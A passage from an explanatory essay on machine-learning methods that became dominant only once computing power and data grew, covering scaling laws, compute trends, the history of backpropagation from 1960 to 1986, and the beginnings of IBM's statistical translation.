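# Neglected machine-learning methods that became dominant when computing power and data caught up

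## Background: methods, computing power and data

Machine learning is the part of computer science in which programs get their behaviour from examples instead of from rules a programmer writes. Many of the methods that dominate it today are old. By 1991 researchers had published the standard algorithm for training neural networks, a type of neural network that would take over image recognition in 2012, and a way to divide a model into specialised parts that many of the largest language models now use. For years afterwards, most machine-learning researchers worked on other methods.

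The usual explanation is that these methods became dominant once computers were fast enough and datasets large enough. Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that even if the data had existed earlier, neural networks could not have reached their present performance without more computing power. This claim is counterfactual, so the growth of computing power alone can't prove or disprove it, and the answer may differ from method to method.

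### Networks, training and tests

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers of units. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. One common function replaces negative sums with zero and leaves other sums unchanged. For example, a unit with inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −1 has a sum of −2, so its output is 0. If the second weight were 0.1, the sum and the output would both be 1.3.

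Without the simple function between layers, a hundred layers could compute no more than one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. A network's architecture is the units it has and how they connect.

Training is the search for good weights, and it usually starts from random ones. The training program runs some examples through the network, compares the outputs with the right answers and boils the mismatch down to a single number, the error or "loss". It then works out the gradient, the list of numbers saying how the error changes when each weight changes slightly. Every weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

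new weight = old weight − (step size × that weight's entry in the gradient)

The program then repeats these steps with one batch of examples after another, often hundreds of thousands of times. For a long time, it was hard to compute the gradient efficiently for a network with many layers, a problem that the backpropagation algorithm solved.

A network with enough weights can memorise the examples it is trained on, so a low error on them doesn't show that it will do well on new ones. Researchers hold some examples back as a test set and measure the error there. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues reserved about 3% of their web text for testing, or 660 million of about 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

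A benchmark is a test that many groups use, with a fixed way of scoring. The most important one in this history is the ImageNet challenge, an annual contest in recognising objects in photographs that began in 2010. Hwang reports that no team got its error rate below 25% in 2010 or 2011, but a neural network called AlexNet did in 2012. Because a score on a shared test is hard to dispute, a benchmark can quickly end a method's neglect. It can also prolong that neglect, since a benchmark with little training data favours methods that work best on little data. Most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), so scores from different decades can rarely be compared directly.

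### Training compute and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for "floating-point operations") used to train a model. Kaplan and colleagues put it at about 6 × weights × tokens, which is a good estimate for most language models. For each token, the network uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition to calculate its output, and working out the gradient takes about twice as many operations, for a total of about six. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights and trained on about 16 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps records of AI models, lists the model's training compute as 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

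A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's error to its compute, size or data. For a language model the error measures how badly it predicts the next token: the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the test text. Kaplan and colleagues trained many transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, with sizes from 768 weights to 1.5 billion. When neither data nor training time was the bottleneck, the loss L followed the number of weights N closely:

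L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

With 1.5 billion weights, the predicted loss is about 2.3, which means the model typically assigns the right token a probability of one in ten. Doubling the number of weights reduces the loss by 5%.

The loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.050, provided that the model size suited the budget. At that rate, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving it takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much. Returns this slow are easy to miss in a small experiment. But they are also steady, with trends that held over more than six orders of magnitude, which is why a laboratory might risk a great deal of money on a larger run.

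Scaling laws matter for neglected methods because a method that does worse in small experiments can do better with more compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that method A has an error of 2.0 in a small experiment and method B has 2.5, but that A's error is proportional to compute to the power −0.03 and B's to the power −0.06. A researcher would reasonably pick A after the small experiment. The two errors become equal at about 1,700 times the compute, and at a million times B's error is 1.09 and A's is 1.32. Researchers who could run only the small experiment would not have seen this, and any who chose B anyway would have got worse results than with A.

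These fitted curves can mislead, though. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most extra compute should go into larger models, with ten times the compute calling for a model 5.4 times as large but only 1.9 times the data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes this as a mistake that the field corrected only in 2022, with DeepMind's Chinchilla model. Under the corrected rule, model size and data grow at about the same rate.

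Loss is an imperfect measure of a model's usefulness. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. It leaves out the later stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Conversely, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own code had fallen about seven times faster since early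 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, but Radar Digital reports that gains on capability measures did not speed up to match.

### Why graphics chips suit networks

A neural network layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units needs a million multiplications, none of which depends on the result of another. An ordinary processor (CPU) has a few powerful cores designed for long, varied chains of instructions, such as those in a word processor or web browser, and it can do only a few of these multiplications at a time. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has many simpler cores that do the same operation on different numbers at once. Chip makers designed GPUs for images, where the same calculation applies to every pixel, and the design happened to suit neural networks.

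In *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, Dean (2022) traces how researchers discovered that neural networks are well suited to graphics processors (GPUs). In 2004 Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung ran a neural network nearly twenty times faster on a GPU. In 2008 Rajat Raina and colleagues sped up some algorithms that learn from unlabelled data by as much as 72.6 times over the best CPU version. Networks also tolerate low-precision arithmetic. Many scientific calculations need numbers of 32 or 64 bits, but training a network generally works with 16, which allows smaller multipliers, so more of them fit on a chip. Google and others later designed chips around both properties.

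A GPU's advantage holds only when calculations can run in parallel. A method in which each step depends on the result of the previous one leaves most of the GPU idle, even if it takes few operations in total. This limit influenced which architectures became dominant.

As an undergraduate in 1990, Dean wrote a thesis on training neural networks in parallel, convinced that using 64 processors instead of one would let them tackle more interesting problems. In hindsight, he writes, they needed about a million times the computing power of 1990, and machines that powerful began to appear around 2008 thanks to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. But a doubling every 20 months gives a factor of only about 1,800 over 18 years, and multiplying that by the best GPU speed-up of the time brings the total to about 130,000. Either the million is a loose figure or a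 good part of it came from researchers using more machines for longer, which depended as much on willingness as on technology.

### How fast computing power and data grew

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), the standard history of training compute, estimates the compute used to train 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. Training compute doubled roughly every 20 months before 2010 and about every 6 months afterwards. Over ten years, the slower pace multiplies compute by 64 and the faster one by about a million. The 20-month figure is based on only 19 systems, with a plausible range of 17 to 29 months, and the change in pace can't be dated exactly because the data contain no sharp break.

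Growth has continued at about that pace. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown by a factor of five a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a billion times as much as AlexNet. However, the leading models are no longer always the ones trained with the most computing power. According to Kaplan in Radar Digital, most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which he credits to algorithmic progress.

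The compute figures below come from Epoch AI and its companion list of datasets. "Pieces of text" are words or tokens, depending on the model.

| System | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (image recognition) | 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | about 1 million images |
| Transformer (translation) | 2017 | 7.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1.9 billion pieces of text |
| GPT-3 (language model) | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 370 billion pieces of text |
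| Llama 3.1 405B (language model) | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 16 trillion pieces of text |

Much of the acceleration after 2010 must be an effect of neural networks' success rather than its cause. People started to spend more on training once the results justified it; chips did not start to improve three times as fast. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth since 2010 to spending. Its current figures are consistent with this, since performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, far short of fivefold a year. For a method that became dominant in 2012, the relevant question is how much computing power researchers could have bought in 2000 or 2005.

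Vision datasets, by contrast, grew in jumps, because somebody had to collect and label the pictures, and everyone else then used the result for years. In 1989 Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs trained a network to read handwritten postcodes on 7,291 images of digits, a respectable number at the time. MNIST, the standard collection of digits from the late 1990s on, has 60,000 training images. The full ImageNet has 14 million images, and the 2012 contest used a little over a million of them for training. *Trends in training dataset sizes* finds that vision models cluster at these two sizes, 60,000 and a million.

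Training a model to predict the next word doesn't require labelled text, so language datasets could grow with the web. A typical language model in 2012 was trained on about 27 million words, while Alibaba's Qwen3, in 2025, was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that these datasets grow by a factor of 3.7 each year. Human-written text can't sustain that growth for long. *Will we run out of data?* (2022) estimates that the indexed web holds about 400 trillion usable tokens, only eleven times what Qwen3 used.

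### Neglect, dominance and delay

A method is dominant when it is the default choice in the leading systems for a task. Dominance is defined per task because a method can be the standard choice in speech recognition for years while hardly anyone uses it for images.

A method is neglected when it has been fully described in print but most researchers working on the tasks it will later dominate use something else. They may have considered the method and rejected it, or simply paid it no attention. A neglected method can still have devoted researchers, as neural networks did throughout the 1990s. Dean recalls that neural networks fell out of favour in that decade because they gave impressive results on toy problems but no interesting results on real ones.

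The delay is the number of years between a method's first full statement and its dominance. A statement is full if a competent reader could build the method from it, so a passing remark that anticipates the idea does not count. Both dates are debatable, and moving either by five years can make a scandalous delay look ordinary. The version that became dominant often contains parts that the first statement lacked, and some of the delay is then the time it took to invent them. A long delay also does not prove that anyone made a mistake, since researchers may have been right to ignore a method that did not yet work.

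There are four competing explanations for why a method was neglected, and each makes a prediction we can check against the historical record. If the hardware was unsuitable (Sara Hooker calls an idea's luck with the available machines the "hardware lottery"), the old version should start to work, nearly unchanged, on new chips. If there was too little data, the old version should improve sharply on a larger dataset but still lose to its rivals on a small one. If a technical fix was missing, the original should fail even on modern machines and large datasets until somebody changes the method itself. If the cause was researchers' beliefs and institutions, including the preference for built-in human knowledge that Richard Sutton criticizes in "The Bitter Lesson", the years of neglect should contain good results that reviewers, funders or rival groups passed over. More than one explanation can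 be true of the same method, and they are hard to separate because a fix may work only on a machine fast enough to try it.

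## Backpropagation, 1960 to 1986

Backpropagation computes the whole gradient of a network in one backward pass, and nearly all neural networks now learn with it. At least five people worked it out separately between 1970 and 1985. Hardly anyone in AI noticed it until 1986, when the psychologist David Rumelhart, with Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, published it alongside some small experiments. A computer of 1970 could probably have run those experiments, so backpropagation fits poorly with the view that methods were neglected because hardware was too slow.

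### The algorithm in numbers

Backpropagation applies the chain rule of calculus, which Leibniz wrote down in 1676. If b changes three times as fast as a, and c changes twice as fast as b, then c changes six times as fast as a. If a affects c by several routes, the chain rule multiplies the rates along each route and adds the results. In a network, a is a weight, c is the error, and the routes run through the units in between. A large network has far too many routes to follow one at a time. Backpropagation works backwards from the error, so it can calculate each unit's effect on the error once and reuse it for everything further back.

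Take a network with two inputs, one hidden unit (a unit between the inputs and the outputs) and two output units, A and B. The hidden unit uses the logistic function, a smooth S-shaped curve that turns any sum into a number between 0 and 1:

output = 1 / (1 + e^(−sum))

The slope of this curve is output × (1 − output). The output units simply pass on their sums.

Let the inputs be 1 and 2, with weights 0.4 and −0.2. The hidden unit's sum is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, so its output is 0.5. Its weight to A is 2 and its weight to B is 1, so A gives 1.0 and B gives 0.5. If the right answers are 0.6 and 0.7, A is 0.4 too high and B is 0.2 too low. The error, half the sum of the squared differences, is 0.1. The backward pass then has four steps:

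1. Multiply each output unit's difference by the hidden unit's output. This gives the gradient for the last two weights: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 for A and −0.2 × 0.5 = −0.1 for B.
2. Send the differences back through the same weights and add them up: 0.4 × 2 + (−0.2) × 1 = 0.6. The error changes this fast with the hidden unit's output.
3. Multiply by the slope of the curve, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, to get 0.15. The error changes this fast with the hidden unit's sum.
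4. Multiply by each input to get the gradient for the first two weights: 0.15 × 1 = 0.15 and 0.15 × 2 = 0.3.

| Weight | Old value | Gradient | New value (step size 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to hidden unit | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.385 |
| Input 2 to hidden unit | −0.2 | 0.30 | −0.23 |
| Hidden unit to A | 2 | 0.20 | 1.98 |
| Hidden unit to B | 1 | −0.10 | 1.01 |

With the new weights the error is 0.085. In a deeper network, steps 2 to 4 repeat for every hidden layer.

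The gradient can also be estimated by changing each weight separately. Raising the second weight from −0.2 to −0.19 and running the network again increases the error from 0.1000 to 0.1031, a rate of about 0.31, close to the exact 0.3. But a network with N weights needs N + 1 runs to get the whole gradient this way. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, their longer account of backpropagation, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams point out that the backward pass has the same computational complexity as the forward pass. Even if the backward pass needs twice as many operations, finding the whole gradient takes only as much computation as three forward passes, however many weights there are.

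In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) trained NETtalk, a network with 18,629 weights, to turn spelling into speech sounds. Testing the weights one by one takes 18,630 forward passes for each example, about 6,200 times as much computation as backpropagation. One training run took about 12 hours on a VAX minicomputer and would have taken about eight and a half years without backpropagation.

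### All-or-nothing units

Neural-network researchers of the 1950s and 1960s wanted to train hidden layers but could not. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a network whose units output 1 if the weighted sum of their inputs exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. This followed the accepted model of the nerve cell, which either fires or doesn't. Rosenblatt wired the first layer at random and trained only the last. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff, at Stanford, trained a single layer by following the gradient of the squared error. When they added another layer, they could train the first only by fixing the second in advance.

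A threshold unit breaks step 3 of the backward pass. If its sum is 0.30 above the threshold, it outputs 1, and it still outputs 1 if a small change to a weight lowers that to 0.29. The slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is infinite. Every route through the unit therefore has a zero in its product, and the gradient doesn't indicate which way to move the weights behind the unit.

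In 1962 Rosenblatt came close in one respect, describing a "back-propagating error correction procedure" that passed corrections from the output units back to the hidden ones. It used improvised rules, and he admitted that no quantitative theory of such networks existed. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), a thesis based on interviews with many of the people involved, cites Widrow's later explanation that researchers worked almost entirely with hard thresholds, so backpropagation never occurred to them. Faster computers would not have helped, because a hard threshold lacks the slope that backpropagation needs. Terrence Sejnowski told Olazaran that replacing the step with a smooth curve looks like a very small change but is "like night to day" mathematically.

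Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT made the limits of the perceptron famous in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. The simplest example is "exclusive or" (XOR), where the output should be 1 only when exactly one of two inputs is on. A single threshold unit can't compute this. Each weight must exceed the threshold for the unit to come on when only that input is on, and the threshold can't be below zero, because the unit must stay off when both inputs are off. The two weights together then also exceed the threshold, so the unit wrongly comes on when both inputs are on. One hidden unit solves the problem by detecting that both inputs are on and switching the output off.

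Minsky and Papert knew that hidden units could do this, but they doubted that anyone would find a good way to train them, and wrote of their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They called for research to confirm or reject that judgement, but many readers took it as a verdict on the whole approach. According to Olazaran, neural networks were already in trouble by the mid-1960s, and the book was only the last factor in their decline. He adds that the book helped later researchers by showing them which problem to solve.

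Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, rejects the claim that research stopped in 1969. In 1965 Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, in Soviet Ukraine, trained networks with many layers by adding and fitting one layer at a time, and a 1971 paper described one with eight layers. In 1967 Shun-ichi Amari proposed training all the layers together by gradient descent, and he and a student used this method on a five-layer network with two trainable layers. These cases show that hidden layers could be trained before *Perceptrons* appeared. They also show how little contact researchers in different countries had with each other.

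### From control theory to neural networks

The backward pass first appeared in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system such as an aircraft. An engineer wants to choose the control settings along a flight that give the best outcome. Each stage of the flight depends on the one before, so the engineer can start from the outcome and calculate backwards how each earlier setting affects it. Henry Kelley published a method of this kind in 1960, Arthur Bryson followed in 1961, and in 1962 Stuart Dreyfus derived it using only the chain rule. Backpropagation works similarly, with layers in place of stages and weights in place of settings.

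The control engineers did not have the general algorithm, though. According to Schmidhuber's *Who invented backpropagation?* (2014), they passed derivatives from each stage to the one before with standard matrix calculations. They did not discuss connections that skip a stage, or how to reduce computation when most connections are absent, but he says these improvements may have seemed obvious to them.

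Seppo Linnainmaa described the general method in 1970, in a master's thesis written in Finnish that included FORTRAN code. He was studying how rounding errors build up over a long calculation, and he didn't mention neural networks. Computer scientists now call his method the reverse mode of automatic differentiation, and *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey of the field, notes that his thesis is often cited as its first published description. The thesis described the algorithm fully enough for a competent reader to implement it. Olazaran objects that such precursors explain nothing about neural networks unless somebody drew on them. That is a fair point about influence, but the precursors still matter to the question of hardware, because they show that the mathematics was available by 1970 and that people were already running it on computers.

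### Paul Werbos and his committee

Paul Werbos, a doctoral student in applied mathematics at Harvard, was the first to apply the general method to neural networks. By his own account, he circulated a version in 1971 and 1972 under the name "dynamic feedback". It had smooth units and a backward pass, both of which Rosenblatt and Widrow lacked.

Werbos's thesis committee found the early version of his method too complicated and told him to consult somebody reputable. He went to Minsky in 1970 or 1971. As Werbos told Olazaran, Minsky replied that every neural modeller knew that neurons were all-or-nothing. Werbos answered that textbook recordings showed nerve cells firing in volleys whose strength varied continuously, so a smooth unit was a reasonable model. He also said that his method got around the conclusions of *Perceptrons*, but Minsky was not interested.

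In 1972 Werbos wrote a simpler paper of about 20 pages that covered only backpropagation in a multilayer network. A committee member now agreed that the method would work, but said it wasn't enough for a Harvard doctorate. Werbos recalled in a later interview that the sceptics on the committee included Yu-Chi Ho, who had written a well-known control-theory textbook with Bryson in 1969. If so, even an expert on the method that backpropagation came from did not see much in the new application. The political scientist Karl Deutsch saved the thesis by suggesting that Werbos use backpropagation to forecast nationalism. The finished thesis of 1974 included only some remarks on neural networks.

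Werbos tried again in 1981 with a research proposal to Charles Smith, then at MIT. Smith thought the idea workable but, Werbos recalled, told him he was the wrong person for it because he was a civil servant. That year Werbos also presented a paper, published in 1982, that explicitly suggested using the method for networks of units working in parallel. Smith moved to the System Development Foundation in California, which later funded Rumelhart's group.

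Most of this account comes from Werbos himself, who gave it long afterwards and had an obvious interest in the story. But Minsky confirmed the central part in his own interview with Olazaran, where he brought up the idea and recognised Werbos's name at once when Olazaran suggested it. "I didn't consider it practical," he said, and he gave several reasons for turning it down: the method typically needed 100,000 repetitions, the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive, and such procedures usually got stuck at a local minimum, a point where every small change to the weights makes the error worse although a much better solution exists elsewhere.

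Minsky had some experience behind this view. Werbos later wrote that Minsky had once built a learning machine that estimated one derivative per cycle by making brute-force changes. Backpropagation is much faster because it computes all the derivatives in a single backward pass, so the machine's failure was poor evidence against backpropagation.

### The Boltzmann machine

Supporters of neural networks, as well as opponents, rejected backpropagation. Rumelhart had rediscovered it by 1982 while looking for a way to extend Widrow and Hoff's rule to hidden layers. When he explained it to Hinton, Hinton argued that it wouldn't work.

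In an interview in the 1990s, Hinton recalled his early objections to backpropagation. One was that if all the hidden units start with the same weights, they receive the same corrections and stay identical. Small random starting weights are enough to prevent this. He also thought the method would get stuck in local minima, so it wasn't worth investigating. He later tried to use it to reproduce an obscure effect, in which a network relearns forgotten material unusually fast, and lost interest when the effect failed to appear.

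He preferred the Boltzmann machine, which he developed with Sejnowski and David Ackley. Its units switch on and off at random, with probabilities that depend on their inputs, and every connection has the same weight in both directions. In the first phase of training, the program holds the inputs and outputs at their correct values and lets the hidden units settle into a steady pattern of activity. In the second, it lets the outputs vary too. Each weight then changes in proportion to the difference between how often its two units were on together in the first phase and how often in the second. This was attractive as a theory of the brain because each weight change depends only on the two units that the connection joins.

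Learning was very slow because it depended on a small difference between two noisy measurements. Suppose two units are on together 52% of the time in one phase and 50% in the other. With 100 independent samples from each phase, the measured difference has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, much larger than the real difference of 2. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes about 5,000 samples per phase for each adjustment of the weights. Sejnowski found that backpropagation was about ten times faster.

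After more than a year of trying to improve the Boltzmann machine, Hinton found that it also got stuck in local minima. He asked for a volunteer among his students to program backpropagation, and they all refused, arguing that real neurons don't send each other real numbers. He wrote the program himself over a weekend. His first test passed eight patterns through three hidden units, where he expected to find a neat code of ones and zeros. When he didn't, he nearly gave up on the method again. Then he saw that the error was zero, which meant the network had solved the problem in a way he hadn't expected.

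### What the 1986 experiments showed

In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, a four-page paper in *Nature*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) derived the backward pass with the chain rule. Their main claim, though, was that hidden units trained this way come to represent useful features that nobody has specified.

One network learned to tell whether a row of six ones and zeros was symmetric about its centre, using just two hidden units and 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible rows. In each hidden unit, weights at mirror-image positions were equal and opposite, so a symmetric row cancelled to zero. The weights on each side were in the ratio 1:2:4, so no other row cancelled. In their longer account, Rumelhart and colleagues say this solution was much more elegant than any they had thought of.

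Another network learned two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 12 people each and the same structure. The trees contained 104 facts such as "Colin's sister is Charlotte". Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input indicated who was related to whom. After 1,500 sweeps through 100 of the facts, one hidden unit mainly distinguished English from Italian, another encoded the person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The network got the remaining four facts right, but with such a tiny test set, the hidden units were better evidence of what it had learned than the score.

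Rumelhart and colleagues had only their experience to go on when it came to local minima. They trained networks on XOR hundreds of times and got stuck twice. When they trained networks to add two-bit numbers using the minimum of two hidden units, about half the runs failed, but one extra hidden unit solved the problem. Their explanation in *Nature* was that extra connections add dimensions to the space of possible weights, and these provide ways around the barriers. More hidden units also sped up learning. An XOR network with two hidden units needed about 245 presentations of the patterns on average, and one with 32 needed about 120. These were early signs that larger networks could be easier to train than small ones, though the problems were simple enough for any programmer to solve in a few lines of code.

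NETtalk was the first impressive application. It read text through a window of seven letters and produced the sound of the middle one. Olazaran reports that it reached 95% accuracy on its first training text, of 1,024 words, and 78% on the next 493 words from the same speaker. DECtalk, a commercial system with hand-written rules, performed better, but it had taken about 15 years of research, compared with a summer for NETtalk. According to DECtalk's main developer, the part that converted letters to sounds took three years.

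Interest grew very quickly, from 60 people at a neural-network meeting in Santa Barbara in 1985 to 1,500 at a conference in San Diego in June 1987. Backpropagation soon became the most widely used way to train a neural network. But machine-learning researchers lost interest in it again in the 1990s, as Hinton recalled in an interview quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022).

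### The second edition of *Perceptrons*

Minsky and Papert answered in 1988 with a new edition of their book. In its epilogue they argued that backpropagation was only a particular way to compute a gradient, and did not get around the basic limits of "hill-climbing", their term for any method that improves a solution by small steps. They said that hill-climbing had always worked on easy problems and almost always become impractical on large ones, and that nobody had proved anything about which problems backpropagation could solve efficiently. Their example was parity, which means deciding whether the number of ones in the input is odd. Rumelhart's group had needed 45,200 presentations to teach a network parity for only four inputs. Minsky and Papert wrote that one couldn't tell whether this was good or bad without knowing why it took so many.

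Much of this criticism was correct. Rumelhart and colleagues had said that their method was gradient descent with all its usual problems, and they had no theory of when it would work. The prediction that it would fail on larger problems was wrong, but in 1988 neither side had evidence from large problems. Minsky and Papert were extrapolating from earlier hill-climbing methods, and Rumelhart's group from toy examples.

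Olazaran uses the dispute to support a general theory of how scientific controversies end. He argues that evidence can always be read in more than one way, so a controversy ends when one side has gathered enough allies, money and good arguments that the other can't keep up. People then describe the winning side as technically superior, but in his view that superiority results from the settlement and can't have caused it. In his account, the controversy over perceptrons closed in the late 1960s and reopened in the 1980s. He attributes Werbos's failure to isolation, and the success of Rumelhart's group to its funding, its colleagues and the growing movement around it.

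Olazaran's account explains well why Werbos's method, which worked and was clearly written up, failed to gain support in 1972, while a mathematically equivalent one became famous in 1986. It is less convincing about why backpropagation then remained accepted. Minsky and Papert still had their prestige in 1988, and their arguments were much the same as before. One important difference was that readers could now program the algorithm and watch it learn XOR, without having to trust either side. Olazaran's method requires him to treat the two sides' technical claims alike, so he gives this little weight.

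### Who deserves the credit

The *Nature* paper has four references: Rosenblatt's book, *Perceptrons*, a 1985 paper by Yann LeCun and the longer account by Rumelhart's own group. It acknowledges that LeCun and David Parker had independently discovered variants, but it does not mention Linnainmaa, Werbos or the control theorists. Schmidhuber complains that several people who republished backpropagation in the 1980s failed to cite earlier work, even in later surveys, and he considers this part of a wider misattribution in the field. He acknowledges that he has a stake in the matter; his history features his own group's work prominently.

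He is right about the chronology, and *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* gives much the same account. The evidence that anyone knowingly took the idea from Werbos is weak. Werbos told Olazaran that he wasn't accusing anyone of plagiarism, but believed his idea had spread by word of mouth. He remembered a stranger at a party in the Cambridge area describing a method that gave all the derivatives in a single pass. Rumelhart firmly denied any influence and said he hadn't heard of Werbos until well after publication. In a reply to Schmidhuber reported by Synced (2020), Hinton wrote that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation.

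In 1988 LeCun reasonably argued that the algorithm was old but its interpretation in terms of neural networks was recent, and that the 1986 work was historically important. Linnainmaa has the best claim to the general algorithm, and Werbos to its use in neural networks. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams were the first to show what it could do in neural networks. The delay before the *Nature* paper was 16 years if Linnainmaa's thesis counts as the first full statement, but only four if Werbos's published proposal does.

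### Could it have happened in 1970?

Papert wrote in 1988 that the influential demonstrations of backpropagation "could have been done in 1970 with ease", and the arithmetic supports him. The family-tree network had about 630 weights, counting each unit's adjustable threshold, and processed 150,000 examples during training. At six operations per weight per example, that comes to about 570 million operations. A computer doing 100,000 operations a second, a modest speed for a large research machine of 1970, would have needed about an hour and a half. The parity and symmetry networks would each have taken a minute or two, and an XOR run about a second. Even if these estimates are ten times too low, all the runs were feasible. Data was not the obstacle either, since the researchers could write out their examples by hand.

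NETtalk, by contrast, would have been far too expensive for a speculative summer project in 1970. Schmidhuber estimates that computing became about 1,000 times cheaper between 1970 and 1985, so at 1970 prices NETtalk's 12 hours would have cost as much as 500 days on the same machine in the mid-1980s. Cheaper computing also led people to accept learning methods that needed more trials. Minsky told Olazaran that an "efficient" method in the 1960s meant one that needed a few thousand trials, whereas by the late 1980s a million was not so bad. Parity took 45,200 presentations and symmetry took 91,200, too many to count as efficient by the 1960s standard.

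Slow computers explain why there was no NETtalk in 1972, and some of Minsky's reluctance, but not why nobody published a network that had learned XOR by backpropagation. Until about 1970, the main obstacle was the threshold unit. After that, Werbos had a method that worked but could not get permission, money or an audience for it. People turned him down mostly because of their beliefs about neurons, hill-climbing and what was worth a doctorate.

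It's less clear that an early demonstration would have changed much. Papert told Olazaran that it would have made no difference, because the science had been around for years and nobody was paying attention. He was defending his own position, and his claim that everybody already knew how to build such systems is hard to reconcile with Rosenblatt's and Widrow's failed attempts. But results on toy problems still did not persuade him or Minsky in 1988. They wanted to know whether the method would work on problems of realistic size, and researchers needed much faster computers to find out.

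## Statistical translation, 1949 to 2007

Statistical translation used no neural networks, and text was the resource it lacked longest. The researchers who ran the 1986 backpropagation experiments could write their examples by hand, but a program that learns from existing translations needs a very large number of them. Until the 1980s, hardly anyone had that much translated text in a form a computer could read.

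### Translation as decoding

In July 1949 Warren Weaver, a mathematician who directed the natural sciences division of the Rockefeller Foundation, sent about 30 acquaintances a memorandum titled *Translation* (Weaver, 1949). He suggested treating a Russian article as English written in code. Codebreakers relied on the frequencies of letters and letter combinations, and he thought that some regularities of this kind held across all languages. He also wanted statistics on how many neighbouring words are needed to tell whether "fast" means rapid or motionless. He wrote that perfect translation was almost certainly unattainable, but that a process with a known rate of error should be possible.

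Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician, had told Weaver in 1947 that the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague for mechanical translation. Hutchins (1999), in *Warren Weaver Memorandum, July 1949*, reports that researchers soon found a fallacy in the code analogy, because deciphering a message is different from translating it. In Weaver's own example, a mathematician who knew no Turkish deciphered a message in Turkish but thought he had failed because the result meant nothing to him, and somebody who knew the language still had to read it.

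Linguists later added deeper objections. In 1957 Noam Chomsky pointed out that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse order are not, although presumably nobody had ever said either. A model based on past frequencies would therefore reject both equally. This argument is strong against simple counting but weaker against models that estimate the probability of an unseen phrase from similar phrases. In 1960 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the example "The box was in the pen", about a child's toy box. A reader knows that the box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen, and Bar-Hillel argued that a computer without such knowledge could not choose the right meaning of "pen".

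Nobody could have tested any of this on the computers of the time. Weaver told Wiener that four million dictionary entries were "not so formidable a number to a modern computer", but ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, could store only twenty ten-digit numbers. Weaver also didn't describe a way to learn translations from examples, so his memorandum was only a forerunner of the method. Decoding was one of his four proposals, and he had higher hopes for a search for the structure common to all languages.

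### The IBM formula

The statistical approach returned through speech recognition. From 1972 Frederick Jelinek led an IBM group that treated recorded speech as a sentence distorted by a noisy channel, and looked for the sentence most likely to have produced the recording. In 1987 the group started applying the same formula to translation. The researchers pretended that a French speaker had thought of an English sentence e, which came out as the French sentence f, and the program had to recover e from f.

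For any candidate e, Bayes' theorem gives

P(e given f) = P(e) × P(f given e) / P(f)

Since P(f) is the same for every candidate, the best translation is the e with the largest value of P(e) × P(f given e).

The first factor, the language model, measures how likely e is as a piece of English. IBM estimated this from short sequences of words. A trigram model predicts each word from the two before it. In *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990) tested how well such a model captures word order. They shuffled 38 English sentences of up to ten words and used the model to find the most probable arrangement of each. That arrangement matched the original exactly for 24 sentences and kept the same meaning for another eight.

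The second factor, the translation model, measures how well e accounts for the French words. It doesn't have to capture grammar well, because the language model gives ungrammatical English a low probability.

### Learning word correspondences

The translation model needs the probability of each French word as a translation of each English word. Counting would be enough if someone had marked which words correspond, but the training text consists only of paired sentences. The IBM group guessed the probabilities, used them to work out which words probably corresponded, and then used those correspondences to improve the guess.

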